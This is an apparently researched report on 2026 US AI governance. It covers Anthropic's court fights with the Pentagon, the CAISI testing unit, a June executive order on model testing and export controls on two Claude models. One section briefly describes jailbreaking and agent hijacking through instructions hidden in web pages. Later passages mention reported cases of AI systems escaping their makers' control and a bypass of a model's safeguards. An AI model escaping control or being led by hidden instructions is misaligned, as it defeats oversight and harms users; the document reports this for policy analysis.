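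Anthropic had to sue twice, because winning against one designation would leave the other in force. It filed both cases on 9 March. The California case also challenged the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company.

### What the courts decided

On 26 March Lin suspended all the measures before her until she could reach a final judgment. Her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and switch to another supplier by lawful means. Less than two weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the designation under section 4713.

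The appeals judges did not decide whether that designation was lawful, and acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions". They compared the harm each side would suffer while waiting for a ruling. Anthropic would lose money, but Amodei had said the designation would not affect the vast majority of its customers. Suspending the designation would have forced the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during an armed conflict. For the time being, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its own contracts and subcontracts but could not enforce the wider ban.

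In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. A company claiming retaliation must show that the constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

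Much of the evidence of motive came from the officials themselves. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The Pentagon had worked under the same two prohibitions for two years without calling them a security risk.

The government's security argument also changed during the case. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The government had no answer to Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access a model after delivery, and its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model, and that the Pentagon decides when to install it.

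Tests protect less than this suggests, because they sample a model's behaviour and can miss faults that appear only rarely. But that danger exists with every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only reason for singling out Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that Hegseth had violated section 3252. Openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage, and the Pentagon's records contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, such as ending the contract. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. This removed a useful check, since an intelligence official with no part in the negotiations might have asked how a company could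 sabotage a model it could not reach.

Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruled in favor of several agencies that had taken no final action against the company.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a security risk under the 2018 act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, Katsas had said that even setting aside the officials' rhetoric and the fear of a remote off switch, the Pentagon would still have the concern that "the model is unpredictable", quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

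The ruling depended heavily on the meanings of "manipulate" and "deny". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. Neither definition requires a bad motive, and the majority found it enough that Anthropic controlled how Claude worked and declined to allow certain uses.

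Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that the majority's reading makes any contractor a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Suppose a company licenses mapping software to the army for navigation but not for choosing targets, and can switch off the targeting function. Under that reading, the army could apparently blacklist the company for enforcing a term the army had agreed to. Henderson thought Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

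Because the statutes differ, Lin and the majority could both be right about what each one permits. Their findings on motive are harder to reconcile, because Lin found direct evidence of retaliation and the majority found none. Anthropic complained about the majority's finding when it asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises the company's other arguments. Anthropic says the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the required notice by asserting urgency in a single sentence, so that an American company received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do.

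By 20 November, almost nine months after Hegseth's post, the full court had still not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### Choosing a supplier and blacklisting one

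Nobody in either case disputed that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes. The lawsuits concerned measures that went further.

| Measure | Who would have to stop using Claude | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Buying from another supplier | The Pentagon | Lawful, and never in dispute |
| Designation under section 4713 | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit in September; Anthropic has sought a rehearing |
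| Designation under section 3252 | Suppliers of the Pentagon's national security systems, in that work | Unlawful, according to Lin |
| President's order | Every federal agency | Lin ruled against most of the agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Every company that does business with the military, in all its work | Unlawful, according to Lin; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |

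The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. The company had an obvious interest in a high estimate, and the government pointed out that its revenue grew in the spring. But Lin's injunction was in force by then, so the growth is weak evidence of what the full ban would have done.

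Some of the damage came from uncertainty, which can drive away customers whom a designation does not legally cover. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

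The Pentagon could have met nearly all of its stated needs by simply declining to buy Claude. It argued in court that ending its own contract would not have kept Claude out of subcontractors' work. This concern is fair because a contractor might build Claude into a logistics system without the Pentagon choosing it. However, Michael did not mention the problem in his memorandum, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already appear to address risky subcontractors. Even if those rules are inadequate, the concern supports limiting what contractors use in military work, but not stopping the Treasury from using Claude or contractors from using it in civilian business.

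### Who should limit military uses of AI

Much of the Pentagon's argument of principle still holds, even though it lost before Lin. Voters elect the president who commands the armed forces, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and neither voters nor Congress gave Anthropic a role. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) wrote that a company may decline the government's business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

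As an example of how such a veto might work, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get permission for an exception to either prohibition. A commander under missile attack might not have time to call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The executive had raised this with a software supplier, but Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

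The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", Axios reported. A supplier can add restrictions when a contract comes up for renewal, which matters most if the customer has no alternative. Michael later admitted that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and promised this would never happen again, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. That dependence gave Anthropic's terms much of their force. The Pentagon could reduce it by using several suppliers, without punishing any of them.

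Anthropic argues that its engineers know how Claude fails, and that it would be reckless to sell the model for work in which they expect it to kill the wrong people. By the same argument, a company should be able to warn the public, because voters and legislators cannot judge a danger that only contractors and officials may discuss. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. On this view, the company was declining to provide a service it considered unsafe.

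This works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic objected to weapons because Claude could not yet do the job reliably, which is a judgement about its own product. Part of its objection to surveillance was that the law had not kept up with the technology. The law may well be out of date, but a company that fills gaps in it by contract is making public policy, and voters cannot remove the company's directors. The company can also change its policy, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

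Still, the lawful-use standard protects citizens only as much as existing law does. If Congress has not considered what AI can infer from commercial data, "any lawful use" permits surveillance that no legislator approved. Congress could set the limits by statute, with more authority than either Hegseth or Amodei has, and the statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used.

### What rivals agreed to

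Anthropic could refuse to let Claude be used in autonomous weapons, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using other companies' AI in them. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* that OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. Hegseth had told Amodei on 24 February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and that none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns or would have a veto over the Pentagon.

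Hegseth's January instruction covered every contract for AI services, so companies that signed afterwards presumably had to accept "any lawful use". OpenAI's agreement reportedly also included a "safety layer". In a staff memorandum obtained by the press, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about the issues. OpenAI had just taken his customer, so his opinion is not strong evidence about how well the safeguard works. A technical safeguard could in principle protect people better than Anthropic's prohibitions did, because it might block a forbidden use, while Anthropic could only object after finding out about one. That would depend on what the safeguard blocked and whether the Pentagon could remove it.

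Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit. But a company that wants to restrict military uses now has to consider that the Pentagon may replace it within a day and then try to drive away its other customers. A single supplier that insists on restrictions has little leverage when the buyer can turn to its competitors. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two prohibitions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a worse model, or compel one of the companies to supply it.

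### One company, several government policies

The government did not treat Anthropic as an enemy. On 4 March, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat to national security and one day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating. He wrote, "I think we are very close here."

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies about it. Within about two weeks Amodei was discussing possible collaboration with senior White House officials, and the White House budget office was reportedly preparing rules for agencies to use the model. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was also reportedly starting to deploy Mythos while another part of the department was removing Anthropic's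 older models.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took this as evidence that the security rationale was not genuine. Bureaucratic politics may explain some of it more innocently. Officials responsible for defending computer networks wanted the best tool for finding flaws, while Hegseth wanted suppliers that would not question his orders, as Graham Allison's model would predict. Each could have been sincere about a different part of the problem. Michael's conduct is much harder to explain this way, since he wrote both the memorandum and the friendly email.

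These contradictions limited the damage to Anthropic, because the company still had allies and customers inside the government. But the contradictions also made official promises less valuable. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Claude models, although other officials had spent the spring looking for ways to work with the company.

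## Which US agency tests frontier models

Officials who want to restrict a dangerous model first have to find out what it can do. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, does most of that work. During 2026 the Commerce Department, the security agencies and the president's allies in business fought over who should test models and how much testing there should be. CAISI kept testing models throughout, but by July it had its third head of the year, and the White House had told it to stop publishing its results.

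### What a government test involves

Testers pick a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, and give the model tasks that a real attacker would have to complete. They count how many it solves and compare the total with other models' totals. They also attack the model's safeguards. In jailbreaking, a tester words a request so that the model answers it when it should refuse. In agent hijacking, the tester hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads while doing a job for someone else.

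CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is typical of the agency's reports. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the model on 16 June. CAISI judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and its hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On these measures, Z.ai was about six months behind the American companies overall but only four months behind in hacking. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), published a summary that uses a scale on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves a task half the time would solve it about 91 per cent of the time after gaining 400 points.

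CAISI did not need Z.ai's help to test GLM-5.2, because anyone could download the model. The leading American developers keep their best models on their own servers, so a tester needs their permission, and needs it before a model's release if the test is to affect that release. Ideally the tester would also get a version with the safeguards switched off, to see what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The developer decides how much to hand over. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm WilmerHale, advised clients to negotiate carefully over model weights, trade secrets and who in government would receive them.

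Some tests are hard for anyone but a government to run. *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report by Gold from about the end of August, quotes former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler on one such test, which checks whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. A company's staff mostly can't check this because they aren't allowed to see the classified information.

A tester who finds something alarming can tell the developer, other officials or the public. A licensing authority could also refuse to approve the model, but CAISI cannot, so a bad result matters only if somebody else acts on it.

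### From safety institute to standards centre

The Commerce Department created the unit in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, as the AI Safety Institute. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for publishing the test results and did not include every frontier developer.

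In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Lutnick still saw a use for a place where companies could have a model checked. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he added, "And we’re not going to regulate it."

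CAISI therefore works through voluntary agreements. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July that nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to its findings. The unit took a new name this autumn, and according to its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also serves as the industry's main point of contact and guards American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These duties can conflict, because defending the industry abroad gives the unit some reason to be lenient when it evaluates American models.

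CAISI's main asset has been its staff. Transformer wrote that it was widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, and identified Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, as CAISI's head of AI safety. A few weeks later, Gold described Christiano as a former adviser.

### A four-day director and a deleted announcement

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI. The White House removed him after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His appointment did raise a legitimate concern, because he would have been testing the models of his former employer and its rivals, but the White House could have checked his work history before he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman,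 would run the centre temporarily.

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that these allowed CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and to do related research, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their older agreements. Within days CAISI took the announcement down. Its staff had to do so and received no explanation, according to a source in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. Gold later reported that the White House had asked for the removal because the announcement would conflict with an executive order the president was about to sign. CAISI also had to stop communicating with the public and stay out of interagency meetings, so the best-qualified testers in the civilian government were absent while other officials decided how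 testing should work.

### Spies or civilians

The question of who should test frontier models became urgent after Mythos, an Anthropic model, found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House, proposed a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that Commerce officials opposed the plan and quoted insiders who called the dispute a "knife fight". Gold found that other officials wanted the testing to go through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and already works with CAISI.

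The security agencies know what foreign hackers can already do, so they can judge whether a model would let them do more. They can also keep a test secret, which matters because a good test of whether a model can attack a power station is partly a set of instructions for attacking one. Commerce mainly replied that companies volunteer their models and would share less with intelligence agencies. It added that foreign governments would see the tests as a weapons programme. Some of Gold's sources thought that only CAISI had the right staff, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work.

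Much of the industry agreed with Commerce, which supports the department's prediction about cooperation. But a company might also prefer CAISI because CAISI cannot stop it. The NSA has a conflict of interest too, because it breaks into foreign networks. It has its own uses for a model that finds flaws, and may want some of those flaws left unrepaired.

Britain's experience suggests that Commerce overstated the danger of involving spies. The interim director of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, and American companies still let the institute test their models. But the institute is civilian, so this supports hiring intelligence experts more than it supports giving the testing to an intelligence agency.

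A third group in Washington wanted as little testing as possible. When Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", other officials quickly played down the idea, and Hassett himself soon denied that anyone wanted "a giant new bureaucracy". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI adviser until March, argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months whatever American laboratories did, so the government should concentrate on strengthening its computer systems. He was right that testing American models does not restrain Chinese ones, but testing them early is also an inexpensive way to learn what attacks the government's systems will soon have to withstand.

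### The order of 2 June

President Trump was due to sign an order on testing on 21 May but cancelled hours beforehand, saying it might weaken America's lead, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. The draft let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 days. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Sacks dropped his opposition after this change.

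Accounts differ on what else he won. The Next Web wrote that the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required companies to report on their most powerful systems. However, Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the signed text nearly identical to a leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found that the only notable change besides the shorter window was that agencies must now consult NIST through the Commerce Secretary. Pompilio and BGR compared the texts, so their accounts are probably more reliable. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory. If the texts were so similar, he had probably won that argument before 21 May.

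The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has five sections. Section 1 states the order's purpose, and section 2 gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening the government's networks. The Treasury must also form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

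Section 3 deals with new models, and its first clause concerns benchmarking, or running every model through the same set of tests. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination in consultation with several bodies, including Commerce, which had the testers and the agreements. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help somebody design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

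Under the next clause, developers may voluntarily ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help select "trusted partners" who will get it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, not the public release. A developer that planned to give a model to hospital security teams on 1 October could give the government access on 1 September. The order does not specify how long the public should wait after the partner release.

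The last clause of section 3 says that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an economic official at the White House, had pressed for this wording. The clause prevents officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but does not stop them from using another law. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to force two Claude models offline.

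Section 4 of the order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Under section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not rely on it to sue if, for example, the NSA kept a model for 45 days.

The order doesn't specify what happens if the testers find a serious problem on day 29. WilmerHale reads it as leaving developers in control of when they release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts or access to federal cybersecurity resources. The Brennan Center adds that developers had just watched the government punish Anthropic twice. After seeing that, a company may well treat a voluntary request as an instruction, yet it wouldn't get the notice and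 appeal that a licensing law would normally provide.

Thirty days is probably long enough for a standard test, since CAISI dated its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model came out. It is less likely to be long enough to test for a new kind of danger or to fix the problems that tests reveal. The Congressional Research Service also lists problems that a longer window would not solve: major developers might decline to take part, and the agencies might define covered models too narrowly. The order also provided no new funding. One of the three agencies in charge, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had lost a third of its staff under Trump and had no Senate-confirmed leader. About a month after the August deadline, people at the AI companies were still telling Gold that they did not know which models the government meant to review.

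### Tests that nobody can read

A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He welcomed the NSA's involvement but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and publish as much as possible. He argued that published findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

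Budd also thought the order let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers. The wording is ambiguous because the sentence giving the director "such a determination" follows mentions of both sharing and the threshold. BGR and Levi and colleagues think the phrase refers only to deciding which models are covered. If Budd is right, a developer might have to ask the NSA for its own model's test results.

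During the pause, NIST still released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, another report on a Chinese model like those Budd had praised. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, still described CAISI as no longer publishing its research.

Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how an unreleased model breaks into a bank's systems would help criminals. But a general ban on disclosure also hides results that would merely embarrass a developer, or an official who had ignored them, and outsiders cannot tell whether a hidden result is dangerous or only embarrassing.

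### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September, after several reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary accord. Six developers joined. Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, under intelligence director Jay Clayton, to carry out the accord. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. It would have plenty of expertise, but it would also let six established companies write rules for their future competitors. This is close to the control over entry that George Stigler thought industries want from the state.

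Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the task force includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Another member is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune. It began work in mid-October, when it told the laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". Its timetable is 120 days, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, and ends in mid-February 2027 if counted from the day work began.

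The intelligence side thus took the lead in coordinating policy, although nobody has reported that Clayton's office will test models itself. CAISI remains in the Commerce Department under its new name, which replaces "AI" with the president's preferred "super intelligence". Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings the industry dislikes. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and money. By 8 November the centre still had no permanent head, and the White House had not said how it would check whether companies were keeping to the accord.

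### The American and British testers compared

CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer put its 2026 total at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan of $10 million. Transformer put UK AISI's budget at almost six times that total, and the Associated Press later put it at about eight times CAISI's $10 million from Congress. Both estimates place the British budget between $80 million and $90 million.

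| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | About $80–90 million |
| Staff | About 30 | More than three times as many |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Findings the public can see | Assessments of Chinese models, with publication paused since June apart from one in July | Flaws in leading American models, listed in the developers' own documents |
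| Place in government | No permanent head; informal reporting to the White House | Chief technology officer also advises the prime minister; works with the National Cyber Security Centre |

OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and its public version, Fable, both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. Transformer found none from CAISI in either company's documentation. CAISI may have found vulnerabilities and reported them privately, but Americans who want to know what a government has discovered about these American models have to rely on UK AISI's findings.

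Money explains some of the difference, but legal power does not, because neither body can block a release. The British institute also has a stable position. Other agencies use its work, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, can take a bad result directly to the prime minister. That access depends on who is prime minister, just as CAISI's access depends on who is president.

Congress could give CAISI a firmer position by writing its duties into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June, would do this and raise CAISI's funding to $20 million. Some members wanted more, but House rules prevented the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill would also commission a study on moving CAISI out of NIST. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce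 Department's job of promoting growth may conflict with safety.

The draft Great American AI Act, one of several wider federal bills, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one but could ignore its advice. By July, a dispute over the preemption of state laws had left the bill with almost no chance of passing in this Congress. Even the smaller bill would make it harder for a White House to abolish CAISI quietly, but it would not require officials to use CAISI's findings.

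### Whether the rivalry helped

Two testers can be safer than one. If each misses a dangerous ability one time in four, and their mistakes are independent, both miss it only one time in sixteen. This works only if both test the model and either can warn whoever makes the decision. Officials made that less likely when they kept CAISI out of interagency meetings.

Commerce's resistance may have had one benefit. CAISI covers biological and chemical dangers, which the order's benchmark ignores, and a single centre run by the intelligence agencies might also have concentrated on hacking. Otherwise the fight mostly caused delay. Eight weeks passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and the signing of the order, and the last twelve days of argument produced almost the same text with a shorter window. In Sean Gailmard's model of oversight, agencies leave an expensive audit to each other,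 but here they competed to control it, though nobody provided new money to carry it out.

The June decision to restrict Anthropic's models was the first serious chance to use a second opinion. CAISI appears to have tested the model a few days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities. Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the decision, which depended more on Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon dealt with Bessent when it raised safety concerns about Anthropic, even though he does not oversee AI testing.

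## The June 2026 export controls on two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick withdrew the controls 18 days later. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before limited the release of a frontier model. The government used export-control law, which exists mainly to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreign rivals.

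### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra filters to prevent its use for hacking.

The only accounts of what officials wanted before the launch come from unnamed sources, and they conflict. A source close to the company told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody objected. An administration official told Axios, for its *Scoop* on the letter, that the administration had asked Anthropic to hold the models back and that the company had refused. The two sources may have been describing different days,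 because officials also spent hours on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable, which was already public.

On 11 June Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told officials that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor and left the models up. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that David Sacks, who was still advising the president, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem.

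Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the deadline. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before releasing either model to any destination worldwide or to any foreign person "wherever located". The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

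Anthropic complied but objected publicly the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that Lutnick had given no specifics and predicted that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted that power to come from a statute with a fair and transparent process.

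### What export control normally covers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. "Technology" here means information, such as a machine's design, needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A laboratory in Ohio would need a licence to show controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, just as it would to post them to Delhi. The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or certain people with protected status. Universities, biochemical firms and computer companies are among the usual applicants for these licences.

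The Commerce Department normally publishes lists of what needs an export licence, but it can also send one company a confidential "is informed" letter that imposes the requirement at once. It has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic used the same procedure but covered every foreign customer.

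Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

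### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the answer crosses the border, but the model stays on a server and the user never sees its weights or source code. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology, and export law deals mainly with possession.

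The bureau itself used to take this view. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as outside its control if no technology or source code was transferred, and Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the law did not already cover it. For models, the Biden administration's rule on AI exports covered only the weights, and the Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would rescind that rule.

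Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a further argument from the regulations. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The rule on deemed exports also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with enough work. Commerce would probably point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But if object code is excluded despite the chance of laborious copying, it is hard to see why that chance should bring a chat with a model under the rule.

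*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers a better argument for the government. Some software for attacking computers is a controlled item, so an answer that someone needs in order to use that software might be controlled technology, and Anthropic does send answers abroad. This would justify controls on dangerous answers. To justify a ban on every answer, including harmless ones, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute. Lutnick's letter also applied to the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help people use.

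The military-intelligence rule is a poor fit for a different reason. It applies to particular countries, but Lutnick used it to require licences even for civilians in Denmark. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process the 2018 act requires for interagency review and public notice. They also asked whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

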